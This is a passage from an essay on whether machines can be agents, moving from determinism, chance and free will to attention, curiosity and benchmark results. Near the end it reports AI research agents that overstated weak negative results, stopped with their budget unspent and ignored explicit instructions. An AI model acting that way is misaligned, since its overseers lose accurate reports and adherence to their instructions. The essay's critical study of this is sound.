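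The standard example of a deterministic process that is not computable is an imaginary device that works through a numbered list of all computer programs. At step n, it lights a lamp if program n would eventually stop, and leaves it dark otherwise. Every program either stops or doesn't, so the device's place in the list determines both whether the lamp is lit and what the next step is. Yet by Turing's halting theorem, no algorithm can produce the same series of flashes. Nobody knows how to build this device, and nobody has found a process in nature that behaves like it. But the example shows that determinism does not imply computability, so someone who believes that physics is deterministic still has to argue that a computer could reproduce an organism.

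If Jaeger and colleagues' argument is sound, it excludes a program that makes random choices as firmly as a deterministic one. Their argument does not depend on indeterminacy, so anyone who thinks determinism itself is the obstacle needs a different one.

### The case that chance matters

The fullest version comes from a philosopher and a neuroscientist in Dublin. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask what it would take for an organism as a whole to cause something, as opposed to being the place where its molecules cause it. They see three threats to this idea. The surroundings might push the organism around, some part inside it might do all the work, or physics at the smallest scale might leave nothing for anything larger to do. They propose eight criteria, each a matter of degree, for a system that escapes all three:

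1. Thermodynamic autonomy: it has a boundary and stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings.
2. Persistence: it lasts long enough to have effects.
3. Endogenous activity: it starts some of its activity itself, as nerve circuits do when they generate the rhythm of walking.
4. Holistic integration: its parts influence one another so much that nobody can single one out as the cause.
5. Low-level indeterminacy: its smallest-scale physics leaves more than one next state open.
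6. Multiple realisability: many arrangements of its parts have the same effect, so the larger pattern is what counts.
7. Historicity: evolution and learning have shaped its structure.
8. Agent-level normativity: things can be good or bad for the whole system.

They think even *E. coli* is more integrated than it looks. Its metabolic state changes how the cell responds to the same stimulus, though textbooks describe a simple chain from the receptor to the flagellum, the rotating tail that drives the cell. Biologists miss this effect if they hold the metabolic state constant in their experiments.

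Low-level indeterminacy is the criterion that bears on determinism. If the laws of physics and the exact state of every particle fixed the next state, an organism's reasons would make no difference to what happens. Potter and Mitchell answer that quantum physics gives only probabilities for the next state, which leaves some room for a suitably organized system to influence the outcome. They call indeterminacy necessary but not sufficient for this kind of causation.

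It is not clear that indeterminism is necessary. The stronger part of their case is multiple realisability, which they illustrate with a neuron that fires when its inputs over a short period exceed a threshold. The exact timing of the inputs usually makes no difference. If one set of inputs above the threshold replaced another, the neuron would still fire, so they attribute the firing to the larger pattern and not to the microscopic details. That seems right, but it doesn't require chance. A robot vacuum that heads for its charger below 15 percent does so whether its battery holds 14.2 or 11.8 percent, and this would still be true if every electron in the battery moved deterministically.

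Low-level indeterminacy also doesn't distinguish organisms from machines, because quantum physics applies to thermostats too. Engineers design digital chips so that random events inside them almost never change a result, whereas in a nervous system some of them do affect the outcome. But an engineer can remove that difference by adding a source of noise to the machine. Physicists also disagree about whether quantum chance is fundamental. In the interpretations of David Bohm and Hugh Everett, the complete state of the universe evolves deterministically. It would be odd if whether a bacterium is an agent depended on how that dispute is settled.

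### Adjusting the procedure

In *Undetermined*, Mitchell (2025) replies to the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, whose book *Determined* (2023) denies that people have free will. Sapolsky accepts that the smallest particles behave randomly but thinks this randomness cancels out at larger scales, so that a person's beliefs, desires and other mental states determine what she does. Mitchell compares this view to a "Justice Algorithm" that would take in a country's constitution, laws and precedents and deliver the right sentence for every convict. He says such an algorithm could not work, because the weight of each factor depends on the others and unforeseen cases keep arising. Judges have to work out the weights as they go, and so does everyone else who faces an unfamiliar situation. People can also reconsider their reasons and, over the years, deliberately change their characters.

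This is a good argument against a fixed table of weights, but a deterministic process can also work out weights as it goes. A chess program may search longer when the position is tense, adjusting its procedure to a position its programmer never saw. It would make the same adjustment again from the same position and internal state.

Mitchell therefore needs a further premise, which is that thinking could be deterministic only if the underlying neurons and particles were. Engineers have long known how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. Suppose that a component gives the wrong answer once in 100 times. If three such components fail independently and vote on the answer, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them fail:

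3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298

That is about 3 times in 10,000, and adding more copies can make the error rate as low as one likes. The rate never reaches zero, so the machine isn't strictly deterministic, but its errors aren't a plausible source of freedom. Mitchell himself says that some higher-order constraint could make behaviour regular despite noisy parts. His stronger objection is that Sapolsky has no evidence that brains are like this. Sapolsky cites many studies in which genes, upbringing and other factors influence behaviour, but an influence can leave several actions open.

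### Harnessing chance

Organisms may still use chance in a way that machines do not. In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent* (*Organisms*, 2025), Noble and Noble argue that all living things harness chance, from the channels in their cell membranes to their social lives. Their model is the immune system. When an unfamiliar germ arrives, certain immune cells sharply raise the mutation rate in a small stretch of the DNA that codes for antibodies. Most of the new antibodies are useless, but the body needs only one that fits the germ well enough.

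They speculate that animals make choices in a similar way. Noisy processes in the brain generate options, and the animal compares these with the problem it faces. They say agency is therefore more like poker than chess. A lion and a buffalo each try to anticipate which way the other will turn, but neither can calculate it.

Noble and Noble do not think that adding randomness to an algorithm would make it an agent, because people would have put the randomness there and a real agent would need to harness chance at many levels. They don't rule out building such a machine, but they suspect that it would be alive.

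However, the procedure they describe is itself an algorithm. Programmers have used it for decades in evolutionary computation, where a program varies some candidates at random, keeps the best and repeats. Running it at several levels at once would be harder, but there is no obvious reason it should be impossible. The objection that people put the randomness there concerns the procedure's origin, so it would apply equally to a program without any randomness.

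### Spontaneous behaviour in fruit flies

Experiments suggest that animals do not simply wait for a stimulus. In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh, Sugihara and Brembs (2007) tethered fruit flies to a meter that recorded how hard each fly tried to turn left or right while flying in place. Some flies could steer relative to a single black stripe, others flew inside a uniform pattern, and a third group had blank white surroundings that did not respond to anything they did. Although nothing in the blank surroundings could have prompted a turn, the flies there kept making sudden turns throughout the half-hour recordings.

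The researchers examined the intervals between turns. If the turns were plain noise, they would have been timed like the clicks of a Geiger counter, where the time since the last click gives no information about when the next will come. Instead, the flies made bursts of turns separated by occasional long gaps, a pattern that resembles the search paths of some other animals. When the researchers forecast parts of each recording from the rest, their forecasts improved if they gave more weight to the moments that most resembled the present one, which is a sign of a nonlinear process. They concluded that the fly's brain initiates turns itself, through circuits with unstable dynamics.

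This is good evidence for what Potter and Mitchell call endogenous activity, but not that anything in the fly is undetermined. Deterministic equations can also produce irregular and unstable behaviour, which mathematicians call chaos, and a finite recording of limited accuracy cannot show whether genuine chance is involved as well. The study refutes a simple stimulus-response picture of the fly, but a machine need not fit that picture either. A program could produce similar turns with no outside prompt by drawing the intervals between them from a suitable distribution.

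### What a random source adds

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro asked whether a machine with a random element can do anything that a deterministic machine cannot. They studied machines that enumerate sets of numbers, which means eventually printing every member of a set and printing nothing else. The random element was a source that produces a 1 with a fixed probability p and a 0 otherwise. They proved that if p is computable, meaning that an algorithm can calculate it to any accuracy, then a deterministic machine can enumerate any set that the random machine has a positive probability of enumerating.

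In the proof, the deterministic machine works through every possible series of coin flips. A fair coin gives eight possible series of three flips, each with probability 1/8. Suppose the random machine prints the number 17 in five of the eight. It then prints 17 with probability at least 5/8, more than half, so the deterministic machine prints 17 too. As it moves on to longer series, the deterministic machine eventually prints every number that the random machine prints with probability above one half. If the random machine enumerates the right set more than half the time, those numbers are exactly the set's members. If it succeeds less often, there is some opening series of flips after which its chance of success is above one half, and a programmer can build that series into the deterministic machine.

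The condition on p is essential because, if a coin's bias were an uncomputable number, a machine could estimate it by flipping the coin many times and so obtain something that no algorithm can calculate. Nobody knows how to make or recognize such a coin. A machine that prints the flips of a fair coin will also almost certainly print a series that no algorithm generates. But the series is different on every run, so nobody can use the machine to obtain a particular one.

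If algorithms can't select what is relevant, the theorem makes it hard to believe that adding randomness would enable a machine to do so. But the theorem is about enumerating sets of numbers, which isn't what a robot in a kitchen does, and random choices can make an algorithm faster or harder to predict.

Whether chance would make the selection more the machine's own is a separate question, and the robot vacuum can serve as an example. Suppose that it must repeatedly choose between the kitchen and the bedroom. It has found dirt in the kitchen three times as often, so it is programmed to go there three times in four. One version uses a pseudo-random generator, a fixed rule whose results look random. The rule starts from a number called the seed and gives numbers from 0 to 15:

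next number = remainder when (5 × last number + 3) is divided by 16

The vacuum goes to the kitchen if the number is below 12 and to the bedroom otherwise. With a seed of 7, the rule gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and 15, so the vacuum visits the kitchen six times and then the bedroom twice. A second version is identical except that a chip derives the numbers from the timing of radioactive decays.

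If the owner resets the vacuum with the seed 7, it makes the same eight visits again, and anyone who knows the rule and the seed can predict them. Nobody can predict the visits of the version with the decay chip, but it has about a 1.1 percent chance (0.75⁶ × 0.25²) of making the same eight in the same order. Both vacuums would then have favoured the kitchen because it gets dirtier. If only the one with the decay chip controls or owns its movements, the difference must be due to a chip that has no connection with dirt, rooms or batteries.

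It's hard to see how the chip could do that. When one option is clearly best, noise can only make control worse. A vacuum with 2 percent of its charge left should go to the charger, and any chance that it won't is a defect. Noise helps against an opponent, since a hawk can learn to anticipate a mouse that always dodges left. But a pseudo-random generator would protect the mouse just as well if the hawk couldn't work out the rule and the seed.

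### Whether the machine could have done otherwise

Compatibilists hold that an agent can choose freely even if everything it does follows from earlier states. Dennett, a compatibilist, pointed out that a person consists of trillions of cells, each a mindless little robot, so having mindless parts cannot rule out being free. He regarded free will as an evolved set of abilities for acting flexibly in a complicated world. In some of his writings he denied that it requires being able to do otherwise. He counted Martin Luther's refusal to withdraw his criticism of the Church as a free choice, although Luther reportedly said that he could do no other.

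List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on Dennett but thinks that Luther did have the alternative of betraying his values. He sets three conditions for free will. The system must pursue goals based on something like beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. He adopts these conditions as a practical definition and thinks that some AI systems may meet them.

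List argues that whether a deterministic system has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. The complete state of the vacuum with the pseudo-random generator includes the generator's last number, say 7, which determines the room it will visit next. Its owner would describe it more coarsely, by where it is, how dirty each room has been and how full the battery is. Many complete states fit this coarser description, and some lead to the kitchen and others to the bedroom, so at this level both rooms are possible. List argues that this is the kind of possibility that matters when we explain choices.

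An incompatibilist will reply that the machine has two options only in its owner's description. A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes if we leave out its speed and spin, but nobody thinks it chooses. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known general version of this objection. If determinism is true, what we do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before we were born, and neither is up to us.

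List would agree about the coin, and probably about the vacuum. He denies free will to thermostats and chess computers because an explanation that doesn't mention choices works equally well for them and may be simpler. But nobody can explain the behaviour of voters and shoppers without treating them as choosing between options, and he takes this as evidence that the options are real. An incompatibilist may reply that it shows only which explanations people find useful. The two sides seem to mean different things by "possible".

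Incompatibilists who believe in free will must hold that some choices are undetermined, and critics object that such choices are a matter of luck. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, argues that choices can be neither predetermined nor lucky. He thinks modern physics does not support the view that the past fixes our choices. On his account, a person who deliberates can have several actions physically open to her and enough control to choose among them. If so, her control comes from her deliberation. The vacuum with the decay chip also has several actions physically open to it, but it does nothing that resembles deliberation.

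Neither side in this dispute gives organisms an advantage over machines. If free choice is compatible with determinism, then determinism doesn't disqualify machines. If it isn't, organisms in a deterministic world are no freer than machines. In an undetermined world, an engineer can make a machine undetermined too by installing a decay chip. The dispute also doesn't settle whose standard a machine uses to select. List imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds flexibly to threats nobody had defined beforehand. The drone might meet all his conditions even though the military decided what counts as a threat.

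### Looking for autonomy without chance

Some researchers have looked for a kind of autonomy that a deterministic or computational system could have. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands (2024), in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency*, a preprint, tried to measure how far a system's surroundings leave its next state open. They used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off and that all update together by a fixed rule. A cell's next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. The neighbours can be on or off in 256 different arrangements:

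| Neighbours that are on | Arrangements | Next state if the cell is off | Next state if the cell is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | off | on |
| 3 | 56 | on | on |
| Any other number | 172 | off | off |

The cell's own state affects its next state only when exactly two neighbours are on. Rodriguez Vergara and Husbands express this as entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Someone who knows the neighbours' states but not the cell's has 1 bit of uncertainty about the cell's next state when exactly two neighbours are on, and none otherwise. The average over all 256 arrangements of neighbours is 28/256, or about 0.11 bits. They call this leeway under-determination, and regard it as a latent form of agency that more complex systems might exploit.

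They then tested small patterns of several cells in every possible surrounding, about 1 million to 17 million for each pattern. The surroundings usually left very little open. For one shape change of a glider, a pattern that travels across the grid, the amount left open was 0.0112 bits. The measure favoured the system over its surroundings in only one case, when an L-shaped pattern turned into a row of three cells. They say this pattern isn't choosing anything, although they think the possibility of choosing seems to be there.

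Their measure does separate two ideas that people easily confuse. A system's surroundings may not determine what it does, even when the system and its surroundings together determine it completely. But very simple devices have this property too. Many thermostats switch the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21, and leave it as it was in between, so whether the heating runs at 20 degrees depends on the thermostat's own state. This is a form of memory, and it gives no reason to think warmth matters to the thermostat.

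Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, also a preprint, ties autonomy to unpredictability. He calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on its present input, if its internal logic contributes to its actions, and if it can both sense and change its surroundings. He claims to prove that any such system that can pursue arbitrary goals can run any program. The halting theorem would then imply that there are questions about the system's future that no algorithm can answer in every case.

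Azadi's proof that an autonomous system can run any program has a gap. He gives the system's internal logic whatever rules this requires and lets it use its surroundings as unlimited memory. This shows that some systems that fit his definition can run any program, but not that all of them can. The robot vacuum fits the definition, and its logic may be far too simple. Requiring arbitrary goals doesn't help much, since bacteria don't pursue them.

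He also claims that such a system keeps generating new information, even if it is deterministic, because the shortest program that reproduces its history grows in proportion to the history's length. This is false for a deterministic system that follows a computable rule. A program can reproduce a million steps from the rule, the starting state and the number one million, and a longer history adds only a few digits to that number.

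Even if these problems could be solved, the proposal would not distinguish organisms from machines. With enough memory, an ordinary laptop can run any program, so there are undecidable questions about its future too. Azadi still maintains that AI systems cannot have genuine agency, but he bases this on Jaeger's work. His own theorems give no reason to exclude AI systems.

Unpredictability is easy to achieve. A two-line program that reads a forecast of its next move and does the opposite will defeat any forecaster who has to show it the forecast. In 1960 Donald MacKay, whom Noble and Noble discuss, made a related point about people, that a choice remains open for the person choosing until she makes it, whatever an onlooker may know about her brain. This openness may be part of what it is like to choose, but nobody would call the two-line program an agent because it can defy a forecast.

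## Programs that learn what to attend to

Randomness doesn't make a selection the machine's own, and a program may be able to select well without it. Engineers have developed several ways for a program to learn which parts of its input to use, which calculations to make or what to study next. These methods are the most direct reply to the claim that no algorithm can select what is relevant, because training replaces much of the work that programmers once did by hand.

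### Attention in neural networks

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. What it does depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Most of today's language models, the programs behind chatbots, are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The central operation of a transformer has the name "attention". For each word it processes, the network gives a score to that word and every earlier one. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using the softmax formula:

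weight of word i = e^(score of word i) / (sum of e^(score) over all the words)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose the network has reached "it" in "The cup fell off the shelf and it broke", and that the scores are 2 for "cup", 1 for "shelf" and 0 for "off". (The other words are left out to keep the sum short.) Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network mixes its information about the three words in these proportions, and what it goes on to do with "it" depends mostly on the cup.

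The scores come from the parameters. The network represents every word as a list of numbers. One table of parameters turns the list for "it" into a new list, the query, and another table turns the list for each candidate word into a key. To get a score, the network multiplies the query and the key number by number and adds up the results. With a query of (1, 1), a key of (2, 0) for "cup" gives a score of 1 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 2, a key of (0, 1) for "shelf" gives 1, and a key of (1, −1) for "off" gives 0. Real queries and keys are much longer, and the network divides each score by the square root of their length.

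These tables start out as random numbers. During training, the network predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch of predictions the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions. If a higher score for "cup" would have made "broke" easier to predict, the tables change to raise that score. The designers choose the text, the layout of the network and the target of predicting the next word, but they don't write the tables or choose what "it" should attend to.

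A large weight doesn't necessarily mean that a word is relevant, and a network may give one to a comma. Neural attention also resembles Dennett's robot R2D1, which examined every item before ignoring it, because a single attention operation computes a score for every pair of words. That is about 500,000 scores in a text of 1,000 words and about 50 million in a text of 10,000. Softmax then converts the scores into weights, none of which is exactly zero.

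The network only partly resembles R2D1. R2D1 was deducing implications, which have no end, whereas the network does one short calculation for each pair of words in a finite text. What the network learned in training is held in its parameters, which affect each calculation directly, so it does not have to search a list of facts about cups for the one about breaking. A transformer therefore comes fairly close to what Dennett asked for, although in the simplest designs every parameter takes part in every step, so the network does just as much arithmetic when some of its knowledge is irrelevant.

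### Deciding what is worth working out

A program can also choose among possible calculations. Computer scientists call this metareasoning, and its basic rule is to run a calculation only if the expected improvement in the final choice outweighs the time and computing power the calculation uses.

Take a navigation program with two routes. Route A always takes 30 minutes. Route B takes 22 minutes if the bridge is clear and 42 if it isn't, and the two are equally likely, so B takes 32 minutes on average. Without further information, the program should choose A. If it checks the bridge first, it can take B when the bridge is clear and A otherwise:

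0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 30 = 26 minutes

The check saves 4 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it delays departure by less than that. Looking up the colour of the houses along route B could not change the choice, so its expected benefit is zero and the program should skip it, however quick it is.

This gives an exact meaning to "relevant" for a given choice, but it seems to bring back R2D1's problem. To find out that the colour of the houses is irrelevant, the program has to consider it, and it would have to do the same for everything else it might look up. In practice, programs use estimates that take little computation. A navigation program can record how often each kind of check has changed its route and make only those that have often changed it, so it never considers the houses.

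The program never considers them because nobody put them on its list of possible checks, which is Jaeger and colleagues' complaint. If the houses along route B were painted for a festival one day and the crowds blocked the road, the program couldn't investigate. A language model that reasons in writing is much less restricted, because it can raise any question it can put into words. The rule doesn't guarantee that it will raise the right one, so one has to test whether it does.

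### Curiosity and the noisy screen

Most reinforcement learning programs get their reward for a task their designers chose. A program with intrinsic motivation gets at least some of its reward for learning, whatever the subject. The simplest version rewards surprise, so the program gets more reward the worse it predicts what it sees. This draws it toward things it hasn't yet learned to predict, but some things stay surprising however long the program observes them.

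In the early 1990s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress instead, meaning how much predictions improve. Suppose a program can watch any of three screens and guesses whether the next image will be light or dark. One screen never changes, one repeats a complicated pattern, and one shows random noise. For each screen, the table gives the percentage of wrong guesses in successive blocks of 100 if the program watches only that screen.

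| Screen | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating pattern | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A program that earns a point for each percentage point of error gets 50 points per block from the noise and will watch it indefinitely. A program that earns points for the drop in errors gets nothing from the noise or the unchanging screen. It gets 20 points from the pattern, then 20, then 10, and then nothing, because it has mastered the pattern. It stops watching both what it already knows and what it can't learn, without being told which screen is which.

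In practice, chance alone typically moves the error rate on the noisy screen by about 5 percentage points between blocks of 100 guesses, so the program will sometimes detect progress where there is none. Blocks of 10,000 guesses reduce this variation to about half a point, but the program then takes much longer to detect that it can't learn to predict a screen.

A more serious limitation is that learning progress doesn't measure importance. This program would keep attending to wallpaper with an intricate repeating pattern while smoke filled the room. A robot vacuum guided only by learning progress would stop attending to its charger as soon as it could predict everything the charger did. An organism that used no other standard would starve, though learning progress is a good way to choose what to study when nothing is urgent, and infants may do something similar.

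### Weighting signals by their reliability

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its picture of the world. Some sources are more reliable than others, so in this theory the brain weights each one by its precision, which is 1 divided by the source's variance (its average squared error).

Consider someone going down unlit stairs with a cane. Her eyes put the next step 40 cm away with a typical error of 10 cm, and the cane puts it 30 cm away with a typical error of 5 cm. The precisions are 1/100 and 1/25, so the cane counts four times as much as the eyes, and her best estimate is

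0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30 = 32 cm

If somebody turns on the light and the typical error of her eyes falls to 2.5 cm, the eyes count four times as much as the cane and the estimate becomes 38 cm. The two readings are the same as before, but they now have different weights. A program can make this adjustment by keeping track of its past errors.

Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke proposed in 2022 that this kind of weighting is central to selecting what is relevant. *Exploring the Mind*, an interview with Vervaeke, summarises their idea in terms of trade-offs. A driver who gives more weight to the car in front gives less to the pavement, and intelligence is largely the ability to balance such demands well as conditions change. Vervaeke's talk *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization* presents predictive processing and his own theory as converging on a solution to the frame problem.

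But reliability alone is a poor guide to relevance. A refrigerator's hum is highly predictable and hardly ever matters, while a faint smell of gas is an unreliable signal that nobody should ignore. Supporters of the theory therefore emphasise how errors change over time, and favour actions and strategies that reduce them quickly. This resembles a reward for learning progress and has the same weakness, because the errors that fall fastest may not be the ones that matter most.

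Vervaeke also co-wrote the main objection. Jaeger and colleagues argue that assigning precision weights presupposes an agent that already has goals, so predictive processing cannot explain where the goals come from. The woman on the stairs cares about the distance to the next step because she doesn't want to fall, and the arithmetic doesn't include that goal. They don't reject the theory, but want to ground it in the organization of living things.

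Their premise about fixed frames suggests a further objection, that the weighting only redistributes influence among the channels the system started with. Adjusting the weights for eyes and cane will never produce a sense of smell. But the woman's senses are fixed too, and a learning system can form new channels from its sensor input that nobody gave it. An image-recognition network starts with pixels and develops internal detectors for edges, textures and wheels, which can then get more or less weight themselves.

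Active inference extends predictive processing to systems that also act to bring their input into line with their predictions. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) concludes that attempts to solve the problem of relevance within this framework have failed, as have those in every other framework in cognitive science. If that is right, nobody can yet explain how people select what is relevant. It doesn't follow that programs can't do it, since programs learned to recognise faces before anyone could fully explain how people do.

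### Language models and the frame problem

Language models have little trouble with the narrow frame problem in everyday cases. In the example of the red object that somebody paints blue and moves to the garden, a current model normally gets both the colour and the place right without frame axioms. It learned from text in which people often move things without changing their colour.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) poses the wider problem to models as a prompt, a written request in ordinary language. This makes models easy to compare, but it can't establish much about relevance in a large world, because whoever writes the prompt has already reduced the situation to a few sentences and left out most of what Dennett's robots had to ignore. Dennett's story was also probably in the models' training data, so a model that warns about the bomb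 on the wagon may have recognised it. Only an unfamiliar situation, with the irrelevant details left in, could show that the model can do more.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to this. It consists of 135 small video games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or, in some games, click on a cell. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out by acting what the keys do, which shapes are obstacles or tools, and what counts as finishing a level. The designers excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid anything that resembled an existing game. The games assume only what the designers take to be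 basic human knowledge, such as that objects persist and may bounce or fall.

The designers required that random moves complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though random play succeeds more often on the easy opening levels. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished all its levels without help. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that every game met this standard, not that any given person could solve them all.

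The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a typical person who completed the same level. The ratio is squared, so that if the person needed 10 moves and the program 20, the program gets

(10 / 20)² = 0.25

or 25 percent for that level. If it needed 100 moves it would get 1 percent, and in practice the foundation stops a program after five times the human number. Later levels count for more. A total of half a percent therefore doesn't mean that a program solved one game in 200. It may have completed some early levels very inefficiently.

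When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to figures revised in April. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent by September. The low spring scores were therefore not proof that programs can't find out what matters in a new setting.

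The 62.7 percent comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The choice of harness makes a surprisingly large difference to the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got only 7.8 percent on the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and had older material condensed into summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize answered that comparisons are fair only if every model runs under the same conditions.

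The Standard harness is the more interesting one for the question of relevance because it lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The model must therefore work out what it will need later before it understands the game. Astra's notes recorded where things were, what each control did and which plans were unfinished, in a shorthand it invented during play. On a second harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed older material, Astra scored 99.9 percent. The gap between the two scores suggests that Astra still loses a good deal when it must choose what to keep, but poor selection can't account for the whole gap because the second harness also helps in other ways.

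Reasoning before each move also saved money. Astra's run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000 at the highest setting for reasoning effort. With reasoning switched off, it cost nearly $50,000 and scored 35.2 percent. This fits the rule of metareasoning that a calculation is worth making when it saves more resources than it uses, but the evaluators, not the model, set the effort level. Scores also didn't rise steadily with effort, since Astra scored only 17.5 percent at the "low" setting, worse than with no reasoning.

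ARC Prize's *Results* lists higher scores since then: 100.00 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These may come from the more generous harness, so they shouldn't be read as a rise from 62.7 percent. The ability is also far from universal. On the same list, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored only 2.55 percent on the games, though it scored 96.5 percent on the first version of the test, where each puzzle comes with worked examples, and 81.7 percent on the second. Extracting a rule from chosen examples is evidently easier than finding out what to look for.

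The best scores come from games that are small worlds, with a fixed grid and a fixed list of moves. Yet the problem of relevance, which Jaeger and colleagues say an algorithm never encounters, clearly arose in them, and most models failed to solve it. The input doesn't label which cells are a wall and which are a key. When ARC Prize let Astra run its own code, the model wrote separate programs for walls, combat and moving patrols in one maze game, and checked their predictions against what happened next. The input had no "patrol" category, and the model introduced one because it was useful.

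There are two reasons for caution. The first is that models could be trained on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers' models had seen many puzzles like those in the first two versions of the test, whether or not anyone intended it. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the test's numbering of colours although the prompt had not mentioned it. Developers could generate thousands of similar games in the same way, and a model trained on them would have an advantage on the private games. The private games differ from the public ones by design, which limits this advantage but does not remove it.

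The other reason is that the games, as ARC Prize points out, have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Every game has a solution that its designer made sure people could find, and the player learns at once when a level is complete. Nothing outside the rules, such as a missing engine block or a leaking boat, can spoil the plan. Success in these games is strong evidence that a program can discover which of many given features matter, but much weaker evidence that it could cope where nobody has arranged for a solution to exist.

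### Open-ended research

Scientific research is closer to a large world, since nobody can list the possible approaches and no signal shows when a question has been answered. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use the web by itself, in this case Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

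The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions that closely resembled those of the original researchers, so they had a good idea of what might bear on the question. But they then tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings, though the data were too weak to support them.

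As instructed, the agents also sent their drafts to other AI systems for review, and over dozens of rounds these systems raised many of the problems that the human experts raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They were much like Dennett's first robot, which knew where the bomb was but did not use that knowledge. The agents were much better at finding relevant facts than at giving those facts the proper influence on what they did next.

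Two of the other failures concern the mechanisms described above. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and hours to spare, although their papers didn't meet their own standard for success. By the rule of metareasoning, they should have kept working. Both also gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards, even when the work had stalled, which a program that properly tracked its learning progress would have detected.

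Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment for one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and nearly every failure recurred. Still, two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach after spending months on the same question. NeurIPS also rejects most human submissions, so a person could fall well short of its standard and still be good at seeing what matters. Neither model was as capable as Astra, and the jump in the game scores between spring and autumn suggests that the result may not be permanent. It does show that in 2026 some capable agents could make a start on an open-ended problem and then fail to recognise which of their own results had any value.

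### Whose standard the programs use

None of this evidence shows much about whether a program selects by a standard of its own. *ARC-AGI-3* describes setting goals as something an agent does partly from "its own intrinsic drive". But every model in the official test receives the same prompt, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Discovering what winning consists of is a real achievement in selecting what is relevant, but the goal of winning comes from the prompt.

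The experimenters also gave the people who took the test a goal. According to ARC Prize, each person received $115 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they completed. We can't tell from the scores whether people and models differ in this respect. If they do, the difference lies in what the players brought with them. A person wants the $5 for reasons unrelated to the experimenters, such as buying lunch, and may decide halfway through that it isn't worth the effort.

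A program that departs from its instructions doesn't necessarily have a standard of its own, just as a clerk who keeps forgetting the rules hasn't adopted different ones. The research agents ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to obtain reviews and how long the paper could be, which Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift. To credit the agents with their own standard, we would want to see them consistently depart from their instructions in favour of something else that they pursued across different tasks. Kirgis and colleagues describe nothing like that.

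The curious program in front of the three screens is a better candidate. It has no assigned subject, it drops one interest for another, and a designer who knew nothing about the screens could not have predicted what it would watch. But it never changes the rule that makes things worth pursuing, which is a line of code that rewards a falling error rate. If someone reversed the sign in that line, the program would seek out whatever made its predictions worse, and it would run just as well as before. By contrast, a bacterium whose chemistry made it avoid sugar would soon starve.

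## Self-maintenance as the source of what matters

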